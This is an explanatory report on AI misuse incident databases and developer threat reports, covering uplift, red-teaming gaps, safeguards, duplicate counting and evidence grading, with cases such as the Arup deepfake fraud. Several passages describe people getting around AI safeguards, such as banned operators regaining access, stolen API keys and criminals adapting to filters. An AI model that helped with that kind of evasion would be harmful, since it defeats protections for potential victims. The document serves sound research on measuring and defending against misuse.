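# What AI misuse incident databases can show about uplift, red-teaming gaps and safeguards

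## What misuse incident records are and what they are asked to prove

AI misuse incident records are collections of real cases in which people used AI to cause harm or tried to. Researchers and volunteers compile some from news reports, and AI companies compile others from what they find on their own services. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit public collection that opened in November 2020, includes accidents and malfunctions as well as misuse. It held more than 1,200 incidents by the time *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) was published. Journalists, companies and governments cite such collections as evidence of how dangerous AI is, and sometimes that measures against misuse are working or failing.

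### One case, from the event to the statistic

In January 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer. It invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The colleagues on the screen were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people's faces and voices. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud about a week later after contacting head office.

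The public account of this event took five months to settle. In February, The Guardian's *Company worker in Hong Kong pays out £20m in deepfake video* (2024) quoted a police superintendent who speculated that the fraudster had used AI. HuffPost's *Company Loses Millions After Employee Duped By Video Call Deepfakes* (2024) described a call in which the employee had to introduce themselves to the group, followed by one-on-one video calls. Those details suggest live imitation. Arup came forward in May and, according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*, confirmed "that fake voices and images were used". On 26 June, the Secretary for Security told legislators in a written answer, the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, that the police believed the fraudster had made a recording from public clips of the company officer. By their account, nobody on the other side interacted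 with the employee, and the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the payment instructions by instant message.

The AIID's editors filed the case as Incident 634, with "Alleged" and "Reportedly" in the title, and attached 30 press reports, including HuffPost's. Anyone who reads only the HuffPost report will think the deception was live, which the police do not think happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a second public monitor of AI incidents. There, *Deepfake video call leads to $25M fraud* (2024) mentions the Hong Kong loss in an AI-written summary of a story about a broader surge in deepfake scams. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, uses counts from the same monitor to chart a rise in reports. It adds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime are scarce,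 which makes it hard to tell how much AI raises the overall risk.

The question the Secretary was answering shows how far apart a case and a claim can be. A legislator had cited a study reporting that deepfake scams in Hong Kong rose tenfold in the first quarter of 2024 from a year earlier. The police, who began counting such frauds separately in 2023, had recorded three, in August 2023, January 2024 (the Arup case) and May 2024. A growth rate can't be calculated from their figures because they recorded none in the first quarter of 2023 and one in the first quarter of 2024. The study may have counted attempts that were never reported to the police, so both sets of figures could be right. The Arup case can neither confirm nor refute the tenfold rise.

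### The terms

An *incident* is a recorded event in which an AI system played a part in harm or near-harm, though databases differ on what counts. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that the AIID accepts alleged harms and requires only a "plausible argument" that they occurred. Hoffmann is stricter and requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The Arup fraud meets both standards. An opinion column warning that deepfakes might one day be used to steal from a company would not count under either, because it doesn't report an event.

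*Misuse* is deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause harm. In 2023, for example, users of the forum 4chan misused a commercial voice generator to make hateful impersonations of celebrities. A self-driving car that fails to detect a cyclist is a malfunction. Hoffmann limits misuse to cases where the user intends harm and the developer does not. She classes apps built to make fake nude images of real people as "harm by design", because the two categories call for action against different people. But outsiders seldom know which tool a criminal used, and the police account of the Arup fraud names none.

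*Uplift* is how much more harm a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available to them. It is measured against a *counterfactual baseline*, which is what the same person would have achieved without the AI system. In the Arup case, the baseline might be the same email and the same story about confidential deals, with a telephone call instead of the video. Ordinary email scams are common enough that police count them separately, with 128 cases in 2025 according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). If the email alone would have persuaded the employee to pay, there was no uplift. But Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first. If the video overcame that suspicion, the uplift could be most of the HK$200 million.

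*Red teaming* is testing a system, with permission, by trying to make it help with harm or fail in other ways. For example, a developer might pay chemists to try to get weapons advice out of an unreleased chatbot. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent misuse, whether or not it works. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) describes two safeguards that followed an update to xAI's chatbot, Grok, which had let users sexualise images of real women and minors. xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

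The last term, *exposure*, is the amount of use, or the number of people or systems, that gives a harm the chance to occur. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows why exposure matters with an example from outside misuse, chatbots' replies to users in the United States who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It estimates that conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations in which users sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share fell from 60% to a third, but someone who saw only the growing number of harmful cases would have concluded that the chatbots were getting worse.

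### Where incident records fit in an assessment of risk

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a way to sort the evidence on whether people are likely to use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use.

Plausibility means that the system can do the harmful task at all, even once. Most evidence of this comes from red teaming, which can be done before release. Negative results are less conclusive, because when testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have missed the prompt or added tool that would have brought it out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

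Performance is how well a system does a task, including how reliably, how cheaply, and how much better than the alternatives. Claims about uplift are claims about performance. In one field experiment, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI, and the legislators answered the AI-written ones only a few percent less often. This result measures performance because the human-written letters provide a baseline. In an exercise at MIT, students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers took notice, but nobody had checked whether the students could have done as well with a search engine. The exercise established plausibility, but people read it as evidence of uplift. Later studies that made such a comparison had less clear results.

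Incident records are one source of evidence on observed use, meaning whether people misuse AI in a given way in the real world. Other sources are companies' monitoring of their own users and investigations by journalists. Goldstein and Sastry suggest looking at what the AI did, who used it, and how often. They want this evidence because forecasts of misuse can be wrong. In the 1980s, for example, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would let the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

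The Arup case is a smaller example of the same point. A tester who had read only the February press would have tested whether a system could imitate an executive in live conversation. The police finding suggests a method that is technically much less demanding, a recording followed by text messages. This also matters for defence, because a recording cannot respond to a request to turn one's head, which is one of the checks that Hong Kong police recommend. Observed use can therefore give testers a better question to take back to the plausibility stage, and Goldstein and Sastry accept that the real process is less linear than their scheme. However, it does not replace the performance stage, because thirty press reports about one fraud contain no measurement of what the fraudster would have stolen without the video.

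### Four questions

People bring at least four questions to these records, and they need different evidence.

A single case is enough to show that misuse is happening, provided that the evidence of AI use holds up. In the Arup case, that evidence went from a police officer's speculation to the victim's confirmation and then to a police finding. The number of press reports is a poor substitute for such confirmation. The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* lists 34 reports on a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group reportedly linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code against roughly 30 targets. Anthropic detected the campaign and made it public in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), so the 34 reports should not be counted as 34 independent sources. A list of cases also doesn't show how much misuse there is. Mengesha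 and colleagues treat the number of listed cases as a lower bound. For some offences, official statistics offer no bound at all. Hong Kong police received 2,143 blackmail reports between January 2025 and May 2026 but, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*, keep no count of those that involved AI, because they regard AI as a tool rather than a category of crime.

It is much harder to establish whether uplift is growing. Booth reports that cases of malicious actors using AI in the AIID rose eightfold after 2022, and cites Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, as attributing part of the general rise in incidents to closer media attention. Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors in any such count: exposure, harm per unit of exposure, and the propensity of people to notice and report. In the simplest case, the three multiply. If AI use quadruples and journalists become twice as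 likely to write up a given case, the count rises eightfold even though the systems are no more harmful than before. Even a real rise in harm per use would not show that uplift is growing, because criminals may have switched to AI from older tools and stolen the same amount. One also needs the baseline for each period. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* describes deepfake fraud and cyberattacks as expanding in number and variety, which may well be true but concerns volume. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more careful about cyberattacks. It finds strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI, but leaves open whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, since better detection could also raise the numbers.

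To find out what red-team tests missed, an investigator needs to know which misuses the team tried, on which model, and whether it did so before the incident. Without this information, a case might be a true blind spot, but it might equally be a risk that the developer knew of and accepted, or one that testers found and a safeguard later failed to stop. Often there is no known developer to ask. According to Booth, more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents from three databases, found that the press tends to report visible or alarming harms. Slow harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, are less likely to surface, so a lack of such cases doesn't prove that the tests covered them.

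Judging whether safeguards work requires data on failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some idea of how many would-be offenders went elsewhere. Counts of account bans are hard to interpret because a company will ban more accounts if misuse grows and also if it hires more investigators. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes this bias in an attempt to build an incident index for insurers. The espionage campaign can be read as either a failure or a success of safeguards, since Anthropic did not prevent the group from using Claude Code against its targets but then caught the group through monitoring.

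A fall in cases is just as easy to misread. Hong Kong police recorded no deepfake scams from January to May 2026, after a long run of public warnings, but the warnings may not be the reason. The Hong Kong Government had counted only three such frauds between January and November 2024. If cases occurred independently at that rate, there would be about 1.4 in five months on average, and about a one in four chance of none. Technology crime overall also fell in those months, by 13.9% on the year before. Losses are even less stable than counts. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that the largest single fraud of the first nine months of 2025 was a deepfake case that cost HK$145 million.

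### The aviation model and its limits

The people who built the first AI incident databases took aviation as their model. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents and publishes its findings so that every manufacturer and airline can learn from one company's failure. Commercial flying has become much safer over the decades, and many people partly credit these shared records. Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database (AIID), wanted similar records for AI, mainly for engineers and product managers to use.

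Richards and colleagues accept that the AIID has fallen short of this aim. It has no investigators and depends on press reports, which rarely contain the technical detail an engineer would need to avoid repeating a mistake. Since 2023 its editors have also tagged public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one. Richards and colleagues still think the database is valuable as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after something goes wrong.

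More investigators would help with malfunctions, but misuse poses a further difficulty because the person responsible hides and adapts. Aviation and hospital systems can collect near misses as well as accidents because pilots and nurses are mostly willing to report them. A fraudster whose video call fails to convince someone doesn't report it, and the employee who hung up may never learn that AI was involved. Mengesha and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied their method to intentional harms. They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and they could classify voice-clone fraud only by measuring exposure across a broad population instead of among the people criminals had targeted. They concede that this is a weak denominator.

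Safeguards against AI misuse can become less effective because people adapt to them, a problem engineers don't face when they redesign a faulty aircraft valve. Anthropic describes cybercriminals who continually try to get around its safeguards, and a safeguard that stopped last year's method may do little against a new one. So when one type of case disappears from a database, an analyst has to consider that the same people may have changed their method or moved to an open-weight model, which they can download and run without any developer seeing how they use it.

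## Building a database from published reports

Anyone who builds a database from news stories has to decide where to look, what to include, which reports describe the same event, how to fill in each field, how far to trust the evidence, and what to do when a story changes. Five public collections have made these decisions so differently that the same publication can add no cases, one case, or several hundred to the total, depending on the collection.

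### Finding reports

The contents of the AIID depend partly on what a small number of people read. Anyone may submit a link to a report, which an editor reviews before it appears, but few people do. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database as of May 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, had submitted 149. The Guardian was the most common source, and the other leading sources were also British or American.

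The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them. It held 905 entries on the same date in 2024.

The OECD uses software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. Language models then discard the irrelevant ones. The document gives two figures for how many entries remain each day, around 10 and around 30.

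The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies reports from the AIID and collects none of its own. According to *How is AI harming us?* by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, it covered 1,600 incidents. A pattern that appears in both databases counts as one finding because the cases are the same.

The newest and narrowest of the five is *AI Hacking Incidents*, a list of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, built it in autumn 2026. Miessler (2026) explains in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that he wanted to know how much attackers really use AI and which tools they choose. The list draws on publications by AI companies, security firms, governments and the press. On 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries going back to January 2023. The only known source for 31 of them is another incident database, so two databases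 that list the same case may both rely on a single news story.

### Deciding whether a case qualifies

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives AIID editors five questions. Is there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown? Did the AI contribute to the harm? Was there actual harm, or a credible near miss? Does at least one source support the essential facts?

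To judge AI's role, an editor asks whether the harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the system. This test is much weaker than the counterfactual baseline used to measure uplift. A voice-cloning fraud meets it even if the fraudster would have stolen just as much with an ordinary phone call, because the theft would have happened in a different way. An entry in the AIID is therefore not evidence that AI made the harm larger.

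The rule on near misses also affects which misuse cases the AIID includes. If a bank employee stops a victim from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer, the case qualifies because something outside the system prevented the harm. But a case usually doesn't qualify if a built-in safeguard works as designed. A chatbot's refusal to help a fraudster is not an incident, so no number of entries in the AIID would let anyone calculate how often refusals succeed.

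The OECD divides its entries into incidents, where AI led to actual harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could have, so a combined count includes cases where no harm occurred. AIAAIC's definition is looser. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote it as covering sudden events that become public, take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and cause or potentially cause harm. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC's entries included a complaint that Adobe had trained an image generator on competitors' images, and scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions. They point out that neither is clearly an incident under other definitions. *AI Hacking Incidents* has no separate category for hazards, but it includes failed attempts, such as a scammer's approach to Ferrari in 2024 using what may have been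 a cloned voice of its chief executive.

Even "misuse" is a broad category. In September 2026, two of the five incidents on the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, concerned American police officers who reportedly used a network of licence-plate readers to track their partners. Both are deliberate and harmful uses of AI, but someone studying chatbot safeguards would have to filter them out.

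| Collection | How cases arrive | What qualifies | What one entry stands for | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions, reviewed by editors | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI is implicated | An event or a bounded campaign | Numbered up to 1,697 (September 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions, reviewed by editors | Public events that cause or could cause harm, and controversies | An incident or controversy | 905 (May 2024) |
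| OECD monitor | Automated news search | Actual harm (incident) or plausible harm (hazard) | A cluster of news articles | 10 to 30 new entries a day |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Copied from the AIID | Same as the AIID | Same as the AIID | 1,600 |
| AI Hacking Incidents | Search of published reports | Cyberattacks with stated or credibly suspected AI use | One operation | 289 (November 2026) |

### Merging reports of one event

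AIID editors record reports, which are source documents, separately from incidents, which are the events those documents describe. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents for March 2026, or about four reports per incident. Counting reports mostly measures press interest. When a lawsuit or a regulator's notice follows an event, editors attach it to the existing incident. They also retire duplicate incidents, so the highest incident number overstates the total.

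Editors do this matching by hand. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could help. Their program turns the text of each report and each incident into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks the incidents by how close they are to the report. They used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. The right incident was among the top three for 98% of the test reports, or 77% when the program had only the titles. In a further test that added the training reports in date order, the figure was about 95%. But every test report belonged to an incident already in the collection. The program can suggest where a report might fit, but an editor still has to decide whether it describes a new incident and so adds to the count.

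The OECD automates this decision too. Its software finds the ten existing entries most similar to a new event, and a language model judges whether any of them belongs with it. Articles can be added to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become a separate event. News of the Arup fraud came out in February, May and June 2024, so a case like it could appear in the monitor three times.

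The opposite error, recording many cases as one, can be much larger. The OECD's monitor has a single entry, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers*, for a study in which Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders did many different things, but the monitor labels the entry an incident and counts it once, as it would a single deepfake.

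Other collections would count the same study differently. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to file an aggregate study as an "issue" if it reports a pattern without identifiable events, so it would add no incidents. *AI Hacking Incidents* has one entry per operation, so it would add one for each distinct operation the study describes. Its entries for February 2024, for example, include separate ones for five hacking groups that used ChatGPT. A researcher who treats each banned account as a case would add 832. In a year with 100 other cases, the total could be 100, 101, 932 or something in between.

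None of these rules is wrong, and the OECD's makes sense for tracking news, but its total is not a count of misuses. No simple correction will fix this, because late coverage splits famous cases into several entries while a large study becomes a single entry. Sidhu and colleagues list open problems in the field, including when repeated failures count as one incident or many. Until there is a standard, an analyst can record the numbers of events, accounts, victims and reports separately, and name the unit with every total.

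### Four ambiguities in 750 incidents

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, AIID editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that the most difficult cases involved ambiguities of time, repetition, diffuse harm and missing knowledge.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm to children taken into foster care can be considered over. Influence campaigns raise the same problem for misuse because they run for years and keep changing. The editors record a single fake as a separate incident if the press has documented it well enough, as with a deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Otherwise, they record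 the campaign as a whole. The 2026 guide allows linked entries for both the fake and the campaign. This makes the cases easier to find, but a total that includes both entries counts the fake twice.

Repetition is a problem because one system can harm thousands of people in nearly the same way. The editors therefore class an event as a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. This is often not possible for misuse, because Atherton and McGregor advise against calling an event a variant if the system is unknown in either event, and victims of fraud rarely learn which tool the criminal used.

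Diffuse harm may be visible only across a whole population. YouTube's recommendation software reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result, but it is hard to identify anyone harmed by a particular video. In 2024 the editors chose to include such cases. The rules appear stricter under the 2026 guide, where a statistical disparity without identifiable events counts as an issue rather than an incident. Differences between older and newer entries may therefore reflect the change in rules.

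The remaining ambiguity comes from facts that outsiders can't establish. Some are known to a company that hasn't published them, and others are lost for good, for example because someone destroyed the logs. Paeth and colleagues add that it is sometimes impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI, which is a problem for a database that uses this question to decide what to include. One of the classification schemes on the AIID, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and stores the passage that supports it. Researchers could usefully extend this practice to other facts. But annotators had applied the scheme to only 188 incidents, and it was designed for technical failures, so it doesn't fit cases such as a deepfake that works as the fraudster intended.

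### Filling in the fields

Each AIID entry has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for the system, its developer, the person or organisation that used it, and those harmed. Krawczyk and colleagues found that these basic fields were filled in for nearly every entry, but the optional classifications were filled in inconsistently. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied a single classification scheme to the whole database. Combining the AIID with AIAAIC is harder still because the two databases share only six fields, according to Agarwal and Nene. For example, AIAAIC records countries and sectors, while the AIID records who was harmed.

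When dating an incident, AIID editors prefer the day of the harmful event, then the day harm first occurred, and use a news report's publication date only as a last resort. A list of incidents sorted by year therefore contains both event dates and substitutes.

The most important gap in misuse cases is the name of the model. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to guess a developer from the look of an image or from a product's popularity. They also discourage the tag "Unknown", which in May 2024 was the fourth most common entry for who had used the system. Editors now write a role such as "scammers" if the source supports it, or leave the name out. This makes searches tidier, but analysts need to know whether a field is empty because no source names the model or because no editor has looked. *AI Hacking Incidents* reports that a model is named in 119 of its 289 cases. Any ranking of models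 by misuse in that database is therefore based on 41% of the cases, and there is no reason to think that the other 59% would divide in the same way.

### Coding by language models

The MIT tracker uses a language model to categorize its more than a thousand incidents, because people would take a long time to do it. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original design. In one request, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet summarized all the reports on an incident, listed the harms, and classified the type of risk, its cause and whether it was intentional. In a separate request, the model rated the severity of the harms from the list alone, because commentary in the news stories had distorted earlier ratings. The tool stored a short reason for each choice so that people could trace mistakes. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two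 points away from a human's.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a better test, a pilot in which two human reviewers and eight models coded the same ten incidents. The researchers measured agreement on severity with a weighted kappa, a score on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and small disagreements count less than large ones. The two people scored only 0.31 on severity, and 0.56 on the risk levels of the EU's AI Act. Several models matched the human level on severity, cause and broad type of risk from the start, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU levels. After the team rewrote the instructions for those levels, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level on all five schemes.

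This is encouraging but weak evidence. With ten incidents, a single changed answer moves some of the scores by ten percentage points. The team also refined its instructions using the same incidents it then tested them on, though it plans to test on new ones. The comparison also favours the models. The human score measures how well two people agreed before discussing their answers, while the models' scores measure how well they matched the answer the two people settled on afterwards. A settled answer contains fewer individual slips, so a model can beat the human score without being better than either person.

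Other studies found similar results. Mengesha and colleagues had a model judge which incidents involved injuries from autonomous vehicles. It agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.69 against 0.56), but the researchers warn that they had too few raters to show that the model and human raters are equivalent. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified the work tasks involved in 286 incidents and reached a kappa of 0.76 with two researchers, below the researchers' own reference level. Its main error was picking plausible tasks that didn't fit the sector. In a misuse database, the same kind of error could lead a model to record a popular chatbot as the tool used when no source had named one.

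Some researchers classify incidents by having several models vote. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 security categories or mark them as out of scope. Voting removes errors made by a single model unless the other two make the same ones. The study treats its results for 342 AIAAIC cases, which include deepfake misuse, as less reliable than those for security incidents.

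With these reservations, the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that about half of all incidents in the AIID were intentional. Malicious actors are the largest of its seven risk categories, and the vast majority of those cases fall under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is generating deepfake videos. The finding on intent is probably among the more reliable ones, because every model in the pilot clearly exceeded the human level on questions of cause.

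The prominence of fraud is harder to interpret, even if the model coded every case correctly. Fraud leaves a victim, a financial loss and often a police report, so it easily meets the AIID's five-question test. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a weapon and then does nothing leaves no event to record. Fraud therefore dominates reported misuse, but its share of all misuse could be quite different.

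### Grading the evidence

The AIID has no grades. Its editors instead put words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" in titles and tell readers to check the sources, which is fair to the people involved but hard to use in a calculation. They are also instructed not to treat an AI-detection tool's result as sufficient proof. A more detailed coding form on the AIID, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lets annotators answer "maybe" when asked whether an AI system was involved.

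*AI Hacking Incidents* grades every case by the strength of the evidence that the attackers used AI. "Confirmed" means the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI, and has evidence such as the company's own logs, recovered prompts, or malware that calls a language model. "Strong" means a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces, such as code that a language model seems to have written. "Suspected" covers plausible cases where the evidence is thin, comes from one secondary source, or rests on the attacker's own claim. Of the 289 cases, 146 are confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected. The Arup fraud is graded as confirmed, and the approach to Ferrari as suspected.

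The grades concern only whether the attackers used AI, so AI may have made no difference to the outcome of a confirmed case. A confirmed case may also rest on a single source. Only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed cases lack a second one. Of the remaining cases in the full set, 201 have one publisher and 31 are known only through an incident database. The lack of a second source is often unavoidable because only the AI company can see its logs. The company's account may well be right, but outsiders can't check it against those logs.

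Dropping every case rated below "confirmed" makes the evidence cleaner but the sample less representative. Company logs exist only when a company runs the model, so misuse is harder to confirm when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers. An analyst who keeps only confirmed cases may conclude that attackers prefer commercial chatbots, when the real difference is that companies keep records of how those chatbots are used. It is better to run the analysis with and without the weaker cases and report both results.

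### Correcting entries

Later reporting can change the published account of an incident. If it undermines the claim that AI was involved, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise the entry or remove it from the incident collection. The OECD generates each entry's summary from three of the articles available when the entry is added, so an early mistake can remain. For example, the first reports of the Arup fraud suggested a live deepfake, and a summary generated from them could have repeated that mistake.

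Databases also add some incidents late, so totals for past years keep growing. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database listed an October 2024 knife attack on three children in Zürich, after the indictment revealed that the attacker had used ChatGPT in his planning. The same month it added a case from Kansas that a local television station had reported in 2022.

Figures from these databases can change even when no new incidents have occurred. The MIT team plans to reclassify the whole AIID with a newer model, which could shift the share of intentional incidents. AIID editors sometimes merge two records for the same company, which changes that company's count. Figures dated only a day apart can also differ. Miessler's newsletter of 18 November 2026 gave 286 attacks, while the site's dataset dated 17 November has 289. Anyone who publishes a figure should give the date of the data and keep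 a copy, which is easy with the AIID because it offers weekly snapshots.

### One case, field by field

AIID Incident 1696 is a typical case of misuse with a thin public record. Police in Vero Beach, Florida, arrested a man they accuse of making and distributing sexual images of women without their consent. The table shows how an analyst might code the incident from its AIID entry and the attached local news report. It uses the grades from *AI Hacking Incidents*, although the case isn't a cyberattack.

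| Field | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | 1 | One man, one investigation |
| Date of event | Unknown | The date of the arrest is not the date of the harm |
| Place | Vero Beach, Florida | Location of the arrest and the police force |
| User | A 37-year-old man | His name adds nothing to the analysis |
| Intent | Deliberate, as alleged | Police accuse him of creating and sharing the images |
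| People harmed | Women, including a former neighbour; number unknown | Police fear that there are more victims |
| Type of system | Image "nudification" tool | Title of the AIID entry |
| Model | Unknown | No product named |
| Developer | Unknown | Cannot be inferred from the type of tool |
| Independent publishers | 1 | A local television station |
| Evidence of AI use | Confirmed | Police describe the images as AI-generated after searching his devices |
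| Legal status | Allegation | Arrested, not convicted |

The same table can list the use of AI as "confirmed" and the man's guilt as an "allegation" because the police are in a position to know whether the images came from an AI tool, but a court has to decide whether he is guilty. The case counts as one incident for now, but the AIID's rules would allow a second entry if investigators document another victim with a separate date and circumstances.

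The two unknowns in the middle limit how the case can be used. It can be included in a count of AI-made sexual images, but it can't show that a safeguard failed, because the tool may have been an app made for this purpose, an open-weight model with no safeguards, or a commercial product whose filters the man got around. The Zürich entry names ChatGPT, so an investigator at least knows which company to ask.

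## Using the records of AI developers and regulators

When someone misuses a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can look up what the person typed, what the model produced and which other accounts seem to belong to the same group. The cases a company finds this way make up its *developer record*. Companies publish parts of these records in threat reports, and new laws require some of them to report the most serious incidents to regulators.

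### From an automatic flag to a published case

In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier, a program that screens requests for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the content worried staff enough to investigate. They found a platform that provided AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. They banned the accounts they could link to it and informed government authorities and other AI companies, but the operator had access again within days.

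Other investigations start with a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based group that the company began to investigate after a lead from WhatsApp. The starting point affects what a company finds, because a classifier flags only what its designers built it to recognise, and WhatsApp is most likely to notice criminals who use its service.

Investigators then have to decide which accounts belong together and who is behind them. Anthropic gives each suspected actor a number, but its confidence about their identities varies a lot. It links one Russian espionage operation to a group that other organisations had already described, but it can't link a China-based user who worked on an anti-torpedo weapon to any named organisation. The number of accounts can also overstate the misuse. In a case about software for a Russian drone swarm, Anthropic linked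 nine accounts to the group, but eight of them did only ordinary freelance work. Hackers also steal the keys that let a customer's software use a model, so their requests look like the customer's. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

The next step is usually a ban. In its weapons cases, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the actor, but a ban may not end the harm. For example, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that the system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it. A database should therefore record the ban as a company action and leave the end date of the harm open unless other evidence supports one.

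Finally, the company chooses what to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. A familiar scam may be left out even if many people use it, so readers can't tell from the mix of cases which kinds of misuse are most common. Anthropic gives some context for its five biological cases. It searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harm.

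### The newest reports

Anthropic's September 2026 report is the broadest of the current ones. It covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (covertly using a model's answers to train a rival model).

OpenAI's newest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, came out on 8 October 2026 and covers two influence operations. Google publishes a report every few months, most recently *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November. Microsoft's most recent report devoted to attackers' use of AI appears to be *AI as tradecraft*, which Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) dates to 6 March 2026. Microsoft (2026) has also issued a new edition of its annual Digital Defense Report, which reviews cyber threats in general.

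| Report | Scope | Period | Cases | Selection | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Seven areas of harm | December 2025 to August 2026 | Six on weapons, five on biology, others in five more areas | Most notable and novel | Methods, and for some cases internet addresses and domains |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Influence operations | Includes articles placed from July 2025 to October 2026 | Two | Operations that used false fronts | Methods and names of fronts, but not the number of accounts |
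| Google, November 2026 | Mainly cyberattacks, with Gemini and other companies' tools | Latest in a roughly quarterly series | Several examples | Examples of trends | Names of groups, attack tools and malware |
| Microsoft, March 2026 | AI at each stage of a cyberattack | No single period | Several examples, including North Korean groups | Examples of each stage | Methods and traits of attackers' code |

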